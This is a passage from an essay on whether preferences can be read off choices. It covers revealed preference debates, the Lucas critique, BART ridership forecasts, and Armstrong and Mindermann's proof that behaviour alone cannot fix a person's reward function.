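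Even then, we can't learn anything from the tickets unless Romeo understands what they pay for, and checking that he does means attributing another belief to him. If the method did work, it would still leave some questions about preferences unanswered. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) argue that we can never tell from choices alone which situations make people better off, even with unlimited data and perfectly rational choosers.

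### How finely to describe an option

So far the options have had obvious names, such as "tea" and "Pizza Vesuvio". Someone has to supply those names, and whether a person's choices look consistent depends on them.

A woman at a fruit market swaps six oranges for a bunch of grapes and, ten minutes later, swaps a bunch of grapes for six oranges. Described that way, her choices seem inconsistent, and a trader who charged a small fee for each swap could take all her money. But she might want fruit that will last the week. In that case, she swapped oranges that were about to spoil for fresh grapes, and then grapes that were about to spoil for fresh oranges. Her choices are consistent once we describe them in terms of what she cares about.

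Schwarz imagines that you pick an apple rather than a banana. You may like apples better, or you may have wanted to leave him the banana, or you may like taking whatever is on the left. You might even have a special taste for apples on Monday afternoons in Paris. To avoid prejudging what you care about, an observer would have to include all these details in the description of the option. But then the same option never comes up twice, so there is no pattern to find. Economists often avoid this problem by assuming that people care only about the goods they end up with. As Schwarz says, real people care about other things, so the resulting utility functions often misrepresent what they value.

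An economist can also make any choices look consistent by splitting options, as with the visitor whose friend offered him tea or cocaine. To limit this, the philosopher John Broome proposed counting two outcomes as different only if it could be rational to prefer one to the other. Hausman observes that this rule requires a substantive theory of rationality, which a record of choices can't provide.

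Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, defends the choice-only view but accepts part of the case against it. She grants that economists need to mention beliefs, but only in describing the options. As Beck presents Thoma's proposal, a description should fit what the agent believes about her available actions and their consequences, and include any feature she perceives that affects her choices. On this account, Romeo chooses between poison and a life without Juliet, because those are the options as he sees them. His preference is still what he does or would choose, and economists need no theory of what moved him.

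It is the best reply available to the Romeo case, but it has problems. Hausman points out that Tony and Vincent would no longer be making the same choice at Bella Napoli, since Tony doesn't think Vesuvio is on offer. So we could no longer tell what people were choosing just by watching them. Schwarz doubts that the first condition is clear enough. Suppose you know that one cup holds water and the other petrol, but you are wrong about which is which. "Taking the water" and "taking the petrol" both seem to fit your beliefs about what is on offer. If you then pick up the petrol, it would plainly be wrong to conclude that you prefer it.

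Beck asks why, under the second condition, a feature should enter the description whenever it changes what the agent chooses. The natural explanation is that the agent's preferences respond to that feature, so the proposal brings back the information about motives that Thoma wanted to leave out. This objection is weaker than it looks, because Thoma can answer that she needs to know only whether the feature changes the choice, not why, and that is still a fact about what the agent would choose. Establishing it requires knowing what the agent believes, as Thoma has already granted.

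Beliefs also come in degrees. If you suspect that the apple is made of wax, whether you take it depends on how strongly you suspect this and how much you would mind. Decision theorists therefore treat an act as a function from possible states of the world to outcomes. Taking the apple gets you an apple if it is real and a wax apple if it isn't. Another function gets you an apple if it is real and a banana if it isn't, but that isn't one of your options. Schwarz argues that to say which functions are your options, an observer has to describe your act in words that hold in either state, such as "take the thing that looks like an apple", but the movement of your hand doesn't supply such a description.

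In another paper, which Beck discusses at length, Thoma supports her view by pointing to how specific these descriptions are. A woman drinks coffee one morning because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To give her a consistent ranking, an economist must distinguish coffee before an important meeting from coffee on a quiet day. She probably has no attitude to anything so specific when she makes the coffee. Thoma concludes that the preferences in decision theory aren't the desires of folk psychology, and that economists do better to treat them as patterns in choice.

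Hausman replies that people's behavior is no more finely divided than their wants. An economist who had recorded her drinks for months would still be surprised when a sore throat led her to have tea on a quiet day. Beck answers that a functional definition of preference can use its role in economic theory instead of its role in folk psychology. Whatever in her leads her to choose coffee on one morning and tea on the other could then count as her preference, whether or not she is aware of it. If he is right, preferences in economics can be real inner states and still differ from what her friends mean when they say that she prefers coffee.

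### Whether patterns can explain

Binmore was willing to deny that preferences explain choices. Critics count this against the choice-only view, since economists often say that people chose something because they preferred it, and a choice can't cause itself. In *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, Vredenburgh (2019) first answered that an explanation can unify facts rather than identify causes. Her later paper makes the bolder claim that dispositions to behave can be causes.

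Her example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of residential segregation. In her retelling, dogs and cats live on a grid, one to a cell, and each has a threshold for the share of its neighbours that must be its own kind. A dog with a threshold of 0.4 and five neighbours stays if at least two of them are dogs. With only one, it moves to the nearest empty cell that meets the threshold. When the two groups are about equal in size and every animal has the same threshold, the grid stays mixed below a threshold of one third and becomes segregated above it. Segregation therefore appears even among animals that would all be content to live in a minority.

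The threshold is only a rule about when to move, and the model doesn't include why anyone follows it. But changing the threshold would change the pattern on the grid, and on the account of causation Vredenburgh adopts, that is enough for a causal explanation. She bases her argument on patterns across many individuals, and allows that information about a person's mind often better explains why that person made a particular choice.

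She gives three conditions under which a behavioural preference may explain such patterns better than a psychological one. The first is that many different states of mind would produce the same behaviour. Some residents may be racist, while others want a mixed street but don't want to be nearly alone in it, and the same segregation results. The second is that researchers can't separate what belongs to the agent from what belongs to the surroundings, as in some models of financial markets, where traders respond to prices by simple rules. The third is that the surroundings leave the agent little choice. For example, a firm in a competitive market has to pursue profit to survive, whatever its managers are like.

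The clearest objection to treating choices as causes comes from Beck. Under expected utility theory, someone who prefers coffee to tea also prefers a ticket that wins coffee on a coin toss to one that wins tea on the same toss. Suppose that her choice of coffee causes her choice of the coffee ticket. Then if someone jogged her elbow so that she ended up with tea, she should take the tea ticket. She won't, because the jog didn't change whatever produces her choices.

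Vredenburgh can reply that a preference is the disposition, not the single act, and that a jogged elbow doesn't change the disposition. But a lasting condition that leads to many choices, and that different mechanisms can produce, is very close to what a functional definition describes. Vredenburgh resists the comparison because such definitions attribute minds to things that don't seem to have them. That is a reason not to call the disposition mental, but her example still involves beliefs, since, as she reports Hausman arguing, the dogs must be able to tell which of their neighbours are dogs.

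### Firms, crowds and single people

Guala thinks the dispute leaves out a third option. In his view, a preference is a disposition that depends on beliefs, so it isn't just behaviour. But the disposition can have very different underlying causes, so it needn't be a state of mind either. In one example, Tony fell ill after eating a pepperoni pizza and has refused it three times since, first because his stomach turned, then after thinking it over, and finally out of habit. An economist can describe all three refusals as one preference, even though their causes differ.

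The differences are larger when the chooser is not a person. Suppose a buyer compares three cars on comfort, speed and price:

- Comfort: X, then Y, then Z.
- Speed: Z, then X, then Y.
- Price: Y, then Z, then X.

A buyer who compares cars on three counts, and takes whichever wins on most of them, can end up choosing X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. A three-member hiring committee can produce the same cycle by majority vote if each member ranks the candidates as one of the counts ranks the cars. The two patterns are identical, but the buyer could escape hers by thinking harder about what matters to her, while the committee needs a different voting rule. Guala's slogan is "Sociology for committees, engineering for robots, and psychology for humans". Hausman accepts the point and now presents his account as covering only human preferences.

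In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) regard preferences as mental states but deny that economists should explain behaviour by processes in the brain. Since they define a mental state at least partly by the role it plays, their disagreement with Guala is partly about what "mental" means. On Vredenburgh's reading, Clarke thinks the meaning of "preference" should depend on the scientist's task.

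An economist who models firms or crowds therefore often doesn't need a psychological model, but she usually needs more than a list of choices. Firms won't respond to a tax cut they haven't heard about, and the price of prison shares moved when investors' expectations changed. A weaker form of Premise 1 still holds for her, in which the rest of the "person" may be only the information available to a company and the rules under which it decides.

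The parts this view leaves out matter more to someone asking what one person wants. Guala counts Tony's usual visits to Vesuvio as a preference because Tony would go elsewhere if his favourite pizza cost five dollars more. A drug habit that no price could change falls outside the theory of choice. By that test, the clerk who stays late out of habit prefers to stay if a drawback, such as missing the last direct train, would make her leave earlier. But an observer who learned this would still not know whether she enjoyed her evenings at the office, which may be what a friend asking about her real preferences wants to know.

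Guala also describes two neighbours who give nothing to the local Christmas fair. Vince hates Christmas fairs, while Tony expects nobody else to give and is sorry that the fair won't take place. A treasurer who needs only this year's total can record that neither gave. But if she is about to announce that forty households have pledged money, she has to know what Tony expected of his neighbours, because the news could change what he does but won't affect Vince. She could wait and see who pays, but Tony's regret is already evidence that he might give. Beck argues that someone who thinks preferences are only patterns in choice has trouble explaining why.

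## Predicting choices in situations that have not occurred

If the treasurer of the Christmas fair expects Vince and Tony to give nothing again next year, she will probably be right. It is harder to predict what they will do if she announces the pledges. Premise 3 concerns predictions of this second kind, about situations that have not occurred.

An observer with a long enough record of someone's choices can predict more of the same. If the clerk has stayed at the office until eight on each of the last 200 evenings, she will probably do so tomorrow, and a theory of her mind would add little to that prediction. The record helps much less once her situation changes. She might get new information or come to expect something different of her colleagues. The company might let her finish her work at home or start to pay for overtime. To predict what she would do in any of these cases, an observer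 needs some idea of why she stays.

### Three models of the clerk

Some invented figures show how much can depend on this. Three models fit the clerk's record equally well:

- Model A (liking): an evening at the office is worth 10 to her and an evening at home 6.
- Model B (fear): home is worth 10 and the office 6, but she expects a penalty for leaving first. The penalty would cost her 8, and she thinks it 90% likely.
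- Model C (habit): her values and fears are the same as in Model B, but she doesn't consult them. She stays because she always does.

Under the fear model, leaving is worth 10 − 0.9 × 8 = 2.8. That is less than 6, so she stays. If she comes to believe that the penalty is only 10% likely, leaving is worth 10 − 0.1 × 8 = 9.2, and she goes home. She switches when she puts the chance of a penalty at 50%, because leaving is then worth 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 6.

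The news makes no difference under the other two models. To tell those two apart, an observer also needs something that breaks her routine and makes her decide afresh when to go home.

| Situation | A: liking | B: fear | C: habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary evening | stays | stays | stays |
| She learns that a penalty is unlikely | stays | goes | stays |
| Something breaks her routine | stays | stays | stays |
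| Both | stays | goes | goes |

Breaking the clerk's routine isn't enough by itself to show why she stays in her job. If a manager moved the whole team to a new building and still found her at her desk at eight, she might love her job. But the habit model would also explain her staying, because the move would have made her think about leaving and she would be afraid to.

Even if the liking model passed all four tests, that wouldn't prove that she likes the office. Perhaps she has quarrelled with her flatmate and would happily go home if they made up. That model makes the same predictions as the liking model in every row of the table, but differs about what she would do if they made up, which the table doesn't include. Premise 3 lets observers reject models, but a model may pass only because nobody thought of the test it would fail.

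### The Lucas critique

Economists had the same problem with models of national economies. By the early 1970s, their large statistical models forecast spending, investment and prices well in the short term, and they used the same models to compare policies that governments had not yet tried. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Robert Lucas (1976) argued that success at forecasting gave no reason to trust these comparisons. Economists now call this argument the Lucas critique.

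The models had the general form

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ).

Here y is the state of the economy, x is policy, ε is a random shock, and θ is a list of numbers that economists estimated from past data. To evaluate a policy, they changed x and kept θ fixed. Lucas objected that θ partly reflects what people expect, including what they expect the government to do. A new policy changes these expectations, so θ changes too.

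One of his examples is household spending. According to Milton Friedman's theory, people spend a fairly steady share of the income they expect over the long run. When incomes vary unpredictably, a good year may be a fluke, so people raise their spending a little at first and more if the higher income lasts. An economist who studies these people will find that their spending follows a weighted average of their past incomes, and this rule will forecast their spending well.

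Then the government announces that everyone will permanently receive an extra 1,000 a year. If people spend 90% of their long-run income, they spend 900 more a year from the first year. The economist's rule treats the first payment as possibly temporary. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a weight of 0.6 on the past, Lucas's formula gives the rule's forecast of extra spending that year as 900 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.6) = 387. The gap between forecast and actual spending closes in later years if the payment stays the same, but Lucas shows that it may not close if the payment grows.

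Expectations can greatly change what firms buy, even when their desire for profit stays the same. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated how much more equipment firms would buy if they received a tax credit for it, assuming that firms would regard the credit as permanent. But governments often want such a credit to be temporary, so that firms hurry to buy during a slump. Lucas calculates that a credit that comes often but never lasts would have about seven times the effect of one that firms think is permanent. A credit that is typically absent for five years and then available for one would have about 4.5 times the effect, or somewhat less once delays are taken into account.

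If expectations change with policy, a useful model needs some other part that stays fixed. Lucas's example of sellers and inflation shows what he has in mind. A seller notices that the price of her goods has gone up. She would like to produce more if demand for her goods has risen, but not if all prices have gone up together, and she can't tell which has happened. Her response depends on two things. One is how willing and able she is to shift work and goods between now and later, which is a matter of tastes and technology. The other is the share of the surprise that she puts down to her own market, which is

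τ² / (τ² + σ²),

where τ² measures how much prices vary between markets and σ² how unpredictable the general price level is. If τ² is 4 and σ² is 1, the share is 0.8. If erratic policy raises σ² to 16, it falls to 0.2, and she responds a quarter as strongly to the same surprise. An observer who took her response as a measure of her willingness to work would think she had grown lazy, though her tastes are exactly what they were.

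This also explains why Lucas expected that governments could raise output only temporarily through inflation. Sellers produce more when prices rise faster than expected. Once they expect the higher inflation, production returns to normal.

"She stays until eight" is like the economist's rule about spending. It combines what the clerk wants with what she expects, so it may fail when her expectations change. A model that separates the two, as Model B does, can change her beliefs while keeping her values fixed. That is a good reason to include beliefs in a model of a person, but her values may change too. Lucas says only that he would expect tastes and technology to be reasonably stable.

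He also accepts that nobody can forecast much when people don't understand the new policy or the government deceives them, because their expectations are then unknown. If the clerk hears only a vague rumour about penalties, even an observer who knows her values exactly can't reliably predict what she will do.

### A railway that nobody had ridden

One of the best-known attempts to predict choices in a new situation concerns the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), an electric railway under construction around San Francisco in the early 1970s. Planners then mostly used "gravity models", which treat the flow of travellers between two zones like the pull between two planets. The flow grows with the number of people or jobs in each zone and shrinks with the travel time between them. Daniel McFadden, an economist at Berkeley, thought such models were of little use for a new kind of transport.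 In his Nobel address, excerpted in Access Magazine, he recalls "Zones don't travel; people travel" as his team's motto.

McFadden's team surveyed individual commuters before the BART trains ran, and interviewed them again in 1975. According to McFadden, the official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of trips to work. His own forecast was 6.3%, and the outcome was 6.2%.

The method shows how someone can predict the use of an option that nobody has had. Each way of getting to work receives a score V, which goes down with every minute and every dollar it costs. The probability that a commuter chooses option i is then

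P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ),

where the sum covers all the options open to that commuter. In a test of one such model, Kenneth Train (1977), in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models*, estimated the weights from 771 workers who had never had the chance to take BART. A minute on a bus lowered the score by 0.0259 and a minute on foot by 0.0689, so these commuters disliked a minute's walk about as much as 2.7 minutes on the bus. To forecast BART's share, Train described the new railway in minutes and dollars and applied the same weights. They play the part that tastes play for Lucas.

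Train then compared the model's predictions with what a sample of workers did after BART opened:

| Way of getting to work | Predicted (%) | Actual (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2 | 59.5 |
| Carpool | 21.0 | 21.6 |
| Bus | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| BART, walking to the station | 7.5 | 0.6 |
| BART, taking a bus to the station | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| BART, driving to the station | 3.9 | 5.2 |

The three BART rows add up to a predicted 12.3% and an actual 6.8%. The model predicted that about twelve times as many people would walk to the station as did. Train then removed that option from the model, along with the four people in the sample who had chosen it. The other two BART rows came to 6.3% predicted and 6.2% actual, the same figures McFadden quotes. If his figures come from here, the close match leaves out the model's largest error, which Train removed only after BART had opened. McFadden says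 his team was partly "right for the wrong reasons", since it overestimated both how willing people were to walk and how many would use buses.

The mistake could have come from the formula, which implies that a new option takes customers from all the old ones in proportion to their shares, even if it closely resembles just one of them. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. If a blue bus starts to run on the same route, the formula predicts that a third will drive, although the new bus gives drivers no reason to switch. But Train tried two models without this flaw, and they still overpredicted the use of public transport by 35% and 22%, compared with 37% for the original.

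Train also checked whether commuters weighed a minute of walking, waiting or riding differently when the journey was by BART, and found no significant difference. The combined effect of everything the model left out did differ. He had assumed that these unmeasured features were the same for walking to a station as for walking to a bus stop, but they were worse for walking to a station. He tentatively blamed this, together with bad data on walking times to bus stops, for the wrong predictions. So the commuters' weights may have carried over to the new railway quite well, while the description of the railway was incomplete.

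Beating an official forecast is also easier than it sounds. Transfers Magazine (2019) describes a 1989 study by Don Pickrell of ten federally funded US rail projects, whose forecasts exceeded actual ridership by an average of 65%. Anyone who had known this in 1973 could have divided the official 15% by 1.65 and predicted about 9%, closer to the outcome than Train's 12.3%. Melvin Webber, introducing McFadden's address in Access Magazine, says that few later forecasts for other cities came close, even though McFadden's models were freely available. The forecasters may be more to blame for this than the models, since planners who want a railway have a motive to be optimistic.

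McFadden adds that people misjudge distances and costs but learn rules of thumb that keep them from acting too plainly against their own interests. A forecast that treats them as maximisers can therefore be roughly right even though they are not maximising anything. This matters for premise 2 because a model of a person may pass many counterfactual tests without describing how the person decides.

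### New people and new questions

A single railway is weak evidence about models in general. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) made a more systematic comparison, using data on 44 groups of participants in gambling experiments from 14 earlier papers. In each experiment, participants said what guaranteed sum of money they valued as much as a lottery with two possible prizes.

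They tested two economic theories. In expected utility theory, a lottery is worth the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their chances. Cumulative prospect theory allows people to distort those chances, so that a lottery with prizes z₁ and z₂ and a chance p of winning z₁ is worth

w(p)v(z₁) + (1 − w(p))v(z₂).

The function v gives the value of money, and w gives the weight people put on a chance. The competing methods were two "black-box" methods, a random forest and kernel regression, which fit patterns linking lotteries to answers without assuming anything about value or chance.

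When the researchers trained and tested each method on the same group, both black boxes had smaller errors than either economic theory in 38 of the 44 groups. On average, prospect theory's error was only 1.06 times the random forest's. But prospect theory did better when they trained each method on one group and tested it on another. They divided each error by the smallest error that any method achieved when fitted directly to the new group, so 1 is about as good as possible. For 90% of the pairs of groups, this ratio was between 1.02 and 2.62 for prospect theory and between 1.02 and 6.42 for the random forest.

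Andrews and colleagues tested whether the black boxes had memorised the quirks of particular groups. They used 30 groups from different countries, nearly all of which had faced the same 27 lotteries. With the lotteries held constant, the methods had almost identical transfer errors, so the black boxes' trouble was with new lotteries rather than new people.

In the researchers' example, a participant values an even chance of 10 or nothing at 3. A new lottery pays 20 with a one-in-ten chance and 10 otherwise. A method that has learned only the participant's first answer will predict 3 again, although the new lottery can't pay less than 10. Expected utility theory, fitted to the same answer, predicts a little under 11 because it includes some account of how prizes and chances combine.

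This supports premise 3 for changes in a person's options. A new lottery is one such change, and the models that included something like a preference predicted choices in it better. The gap was smaller when each method could learn from three groups instead of one, so a black box trained on enough varied data might close it. Choices after a policy change are harder to predict. Andrews and colleagues point out that the periods before and after a change are unlikely to be the interchangeable samples that their basic method requires, and that to judge such predictions one would want a collection of past changes with data from before and after each. The treasurer, for example, could look at what happened at other fairs when somebody announced the pledges.

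### Knowing what someone would do but not what they want

An observer can sometimes predict what someone would do without first finding out their preferences. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) studies people and firms whose present choices affect their later options. Data on their choices generally fit many different sets of payoffs, but the paper shows that some counterfactual questions have the same answer whichever set is correct.

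Suppose a shopkeeper decides each year whether to be in business. An observer knows when she opens and closes but not what it costs her. Perhaps it costs 50 to open the shop and 10 a year to run it, and she gets nothing back when she closes. Or perhaps it costs 70 to open and 9 a year to run, and she can sell the fittings for 20 when she leaves. Let money a year from now be worth 95% of money today. One year in business then costs

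50 + 10 = 60

on the first set of figures, and

70 + 9 − 0.95 × 20 = 60

on the second. The two sets also agree for two years, or any other number, so she would open and close at the same times on either. Watching her for longer won't help.

Suppose the council considers a grant of 5 to anyone who opens a shop. This lowers the cost by 5 on both sets of figures, so the observer can predict its effect without knowing which is right. If the council instead offers to pay 20% of the opening cost, the offer is worth 10 on the first set and 14 on the second. If there is a year in which 14 would persuade her to open and 10 would not, the observer can't predict her choice that year without learning more about her costs.

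Kalouptsidi and colleagues find both kinds of counterfactual in a model of firms that enter and leave a market and in a model of how farmers use their land. Even when the data don't determine the answer, they may narrow its range. In *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues work out the narrowest range that a model and its data allow. For instance, if the observer knows the fittings would sell for between 0 and 20, the council's offer is worth between 10 and 14.

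This result is consistent with premise 3, that a correct claim about preferences should lead to correct counterfactual predictions. But an observer can make correct predictions, even about situations that have never occurred, without having the preferences right. Someone who said that the shopkeeper would hate to lose her opening costs because they were 70 might predict her response to the grant perfectly and still be wrong about the 70. This leaves open whether even a complete account of her behaviour could settle the matter.

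### Which counterfactuals count

Premise 3 can't require a preference to hold in every imaginable situation. If surgeons gave the clerk someone else's brain, she might love the office, but that has no bearing on whether she likes it now.

The LessWrong essay *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?* suggests one way to make the distinction, using an example from electronics. An engineer connects a 1,000-ohm resistor to a supply that keeps the voltage at 1 volt, and a current of 1 milliamp flows. In a second circuit, the supply keeps the current at 1 milliamp, and the voltage across the same kind of resistor is 1 volt. The readings are identical, but if the engineer puts in a 2,000-ohm resistor, the current halves in the first circuit and the voltage doubles in the second. Like the liking and fear models of the clerk, the circuits differ only in what would happen if something changed.

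The essay then observes that some counterfactual questions belong together because a small amount of information is enough to answer them all. Someone who knows a circuit's resistance and type of supply can answer a whole range of questions about voltage and current, but not how much the circuit weighs. Similarly, someone who knows what home and office are worth to the clerk, what she expects, and how strong her habit is can answer questions about penalties, overtime pay, colleagues and train times, but not what she would do after a stroke. On this approach, the counterfactual questions that matter for her preferences are the ones that can be answered from this short list of facts.

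Someone still has to decide which questions to ask. One commenter objected that unless the engineer actually changes the resistor, the essay only explains counterfactuals with more counterfactuals. The author largely agreed that counterfactuals belong to our description of the world and not to the world itself, but replied that a description has to match the world to be useful, which leaves much less freedom than one might think. That seems right for the clerk, because an observer who dismissed every evening she went home as "not about her preferences" would soon have a useless model.

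Taylor considers only situations that real people with ordinary limits could face. Coherent extrapolated volition is much more demanding. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as a goal for a very powerful AI. It is roughly what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, had become more like the people they want to be and had developed together, as far as their wishes would then agree.

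Taylor objects that nobody can compute what such improved people would want, and that the answer wouldn't predict what people do in the situations they actually face, where they know slightly more than before and are no smarter.

The best reply is that ordinary counterfactuals are the easy end of the same scale. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. He picks box A, but the diamond is in box B. He would have picked B if he had known, so in one sense he wants B. Taylor could accept this, since anyone can open the boxes and see what Fred does. Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. Fred would agree about box B immediately. Other wishes would make sense to him only after years of education, and some would baffle him. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for how unpredictable the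 result is, and proposes that an AI should stop rather than guess when there is too much of it. The complaint about computing the answer is therefore strongest for wishes at a great distance from the actual person.

Yudkowsky was asking what would count as helping someone, which is a different question from what that person will choose. He imagines that Fred has decided to kill Steve. Fred says it is because Steve hurts people, but the real reason is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by his plan if he hated Steve less. A model of the kind Taylor wants might predict exactly when Fred would attack and what would deter him, but it would be strange to conclude from those predictions that lending Fred a weapon would help him.

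The reply gives a reason why someone might care about distant extrapolations, but it doesn't make them good evidence of what a person prefers now. If an observer claims that a vastly wiser Fred would give up chess, nothing Fred does this year could count against it. Yudkowsky similarly thinks that, in everyday life, people shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to. Taylor's ordinary situations are therefore the better test of a claim about the clerk's real preferences. What a wiser clerk would choose may still matter to someone deciding how to treat her.

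### Changing tastes and questions that change the answer

Even in ordinary situations, choices are hard to predict when a person's tastes depend on the situation. Stuart Armstrong, who works on how AI systems could infer human values, gives a simple example in *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction*. He might prefer apples during the week and oranges at weekends, or he might want an orange only because he has been eating apples all week.

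An observer who sees the switch could say that his preference has changed, or that he has always had one preference that depends on what he ate before. The second description is more useful if it keeps predicting his choices. It implies that he would want an apple after a week of oranges, which anyone can check. If that prediction fails, the observer has only invented a rule to fit one Saturday, much as an economist can make any set of choices look consistent by treating one option as several.

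People can also be wrong about their own future tastes. Suppose Armstrong wants an apple today and will want an orange tomorrow, but mistakenly expects to want another apple. If a friend asks today what to buy for tomorrow, he will say "apples". His answer is honest, but it wrongly predicts what he would choose tomorrow. Armstrong takes this as a strong practical reason to assess preferences over a period rather than at one moment. He mentions that, in theory, one could instead credit him today with a wish to follow his different tastes at different times.

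Another problem is that asking someone about a preference can change it. Armstrong (2019) gives an example in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, which are brief questions about what a person would say or do in an imagined situation. In the example, someone has to put a price on a small violin. If an observer could ask for the price many times without affecting the person, the answers might average about 5.5, but they would vary systematically, perhaps with the time of day or with whether the observer truthfully mentioned that the violin was handmade. The observer would then have to decide whether the average, the morning judgement or the evening judgement best represented the person.

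Armstrong says that in real life the observer can ask only once or twice before the person's attitude to the violin changes. A commenter wondered whether the later answers are less reliable, since people's opinions usually improve as they think. That is a fair point about someone who had never considered the price of a violin, but it doesn't help an observer who wants to know what the person would have paid without being asked.

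Armstrong suggests learning how the person values things in general. If they usually offer a fifth more in the evening, an evening offer of 6 for the violin corresponds to about 5 at other times. One answer about the violin is then enough, because the rest of the model comes from how they value other objects. McFadden came to think that carefully designed hypothetical choices still help to forecast demand for things that people haven't tried.

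Asking someone about a hypothetical choice can change what she later does, which limits what the asker can learn. Suppose a clerk regularly stays at the office past six, and a friend asks whether she would go home at six if nobody minded. If she stays because she likes the office, she says no and carries on as before. If she stays out of habit, the question may make her think about it for the first time in years, and his wording may also suggest that nobody does mind. The next day she goes home at six. Unless his question created the wish to leave, he has good evidence that she wasn't staying because she liked it, but he can no longer find out what she would have done if he hadn't asked.

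## Why full knowledge of behaviour still leaves preferences open

Suppose the clerk's friend has a complete and accurate list of what she would do in every situation she could face. He still can't work out from the list alone what she prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that any preferences are compatible with such a list.

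Armstrong and his co-author Sören Mindermann wanted to know whether an AI system could learn what people value by watching them. The usual method, inverse reinforcement learning, uses a person's behaviour to infer their reward function, which assigns a number to how much they value each action in each situation. The method normally assumes that people do what is best according to their own values, apart from random mistakes. But people also make systematic mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an observer could infer without assuming how rational the person is.

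### One policy and every possible reward

In their setting, a person has a reward function R, with values from −1 to 1, and a planner p, which turns reward functions into policies. A policy π gives one action for every situation. The planner includes everything between what the person values and what she does, such as false beliefs, forgetfulness and bias. A situation can include her whole history, so the policy also covers what she would do after a pay rise or a quarrel, and what she would say if someone asked her about it.

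The observer knows the whole policy and how each action changes the situation. He looks for a planner and a reward function that together produce the policy:

p(R) = π.

Inferring preferences from behaviour is like looking for two numbers that multiply to 12. Someone who knows that one of them is 3 can work out the other, but otherwise 2 and 6 fit as well as 3 and 4.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem has two parts. For any policy π and reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. For any planner p and any policy π that p can produce, there is a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

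The first half holds because one possible planner produces π from every reward function, including R. The second half only restates what it means for p to be able to produce π. Both proofs are trivial by the paper's own account, but their consequence is important. The clerk's behaviour rules out no reward function if the observer allows every planner. He may learn a good deal from her behaviour once he settles on one planner, but what he learns depends on which one he chose.

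The paper also considers what this ignorance could cost someone who acts on the clerk's behalf. Write V(π, R) for the total reward that a policy can expect to bring under R from a given starting point, and V*(R) for the most that any policy could bring. The regret of a policy is the difference:

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R).

Then, whatever policy π the helper follows,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

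However the helper acts, there is some reward function under which it does at least half as badly as anyone could. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved this in 2017 for agents that receive corrupted reward signals, and Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to planners.

The half comes from comparing the helper's regret under R and under −R, which reverses the sign of every value. Let M be the worst possible regret, and suppose policy π′ has this regret under R. The helper's own policy π has regret V*(R) − V(π, R) under R. Under −R, the helper could have followed π′, so his regret is at least V(π, R) − V(π′, R). These two amounts add up to V*(R) − V(π′, R) = M, so at least one of them is M/2 or more.

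For example, suppose the friend can either send a taxi to take the clerk home at six or leave her at the office. One place is worth 1 to her and the other −1, but he doesn't know which is which. If he picks the wrong one, she ends up 2 worse off than if he had picked the right one. If he tosses a coin, her expected loss is 1, half the worst loss, whichever place is better for her, and he can't guarantee a smaller expected loss.

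### Three clerks who behave alike

Most of the reward functions that the theorem allows are absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann pick out three pairs that they call degenerate, and the clerk can illustrate all of them. Suppose she stays at the office when her colleagues stay and leaves when they leave. If these are the only two situations, her policy is "stay, leave".

| Pair | Others stay: value of staying, leaving | Others leave: value of staying, leaving | Planner |
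|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | produces "stay, leave" whatever the values |
| Greedy | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | takes the action with the higher value |
| Anti-greedy | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | takes the action with the lower value |

The indifferent clerk wants nothing and follows her policy anyway. The greedy clerk stays when the others stay and leaves when they leave, because each time she values that choice at 1 and the alternative at 0. The anti-greedy clerk values whatever she does at −1 and the alternative at 0, but her planner always picks the worse option, so she too stays and leaves when the others do.

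Adding more situations would not distinguish these clerks. Suppose the policy also says that the clerk goes home on an evening when the others stay but she has learned that nobody will penalise her for leaving. The greedy pair then needs another reward of 1 for leaving, the anti-greedy pair needs another −1, and the indifferent planner only has to produce a longer policy. All three pass every test of the kind in premise 3 that concerns what she would do.

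The greedy pair is more or less the choice-only view expressed in numbers, since the clerk values exactly what she chooses, so a defender of that view wouldn't find the pair absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that economists can often treat people this way as an approximation, but they point out that someone can fail to reach a goal without wanting to fail, which the greedy pair rules out.

This ambiguity also differs from the one about the shopkeeper, whose opening costs might be 50 or 70. An observer could have learned more about her costs by seeing her respond to a different kind of subsidy. Armstrong and Mindermann note that if a person always acts optimally, observing them in enough environments removes much of the ambiguity. Observing more environments doesn't help when the planner is unknown too, because the three clerks behave identically in every environment.

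### Whether simplicity can decide

When several theories fit the same facts, scientists commonly prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. The three clerks look contrived, so this rule might exclude them. Armstrong and Mindermann test this by measuring the complexity of a pair as the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, called its Kolmogorov complexity.

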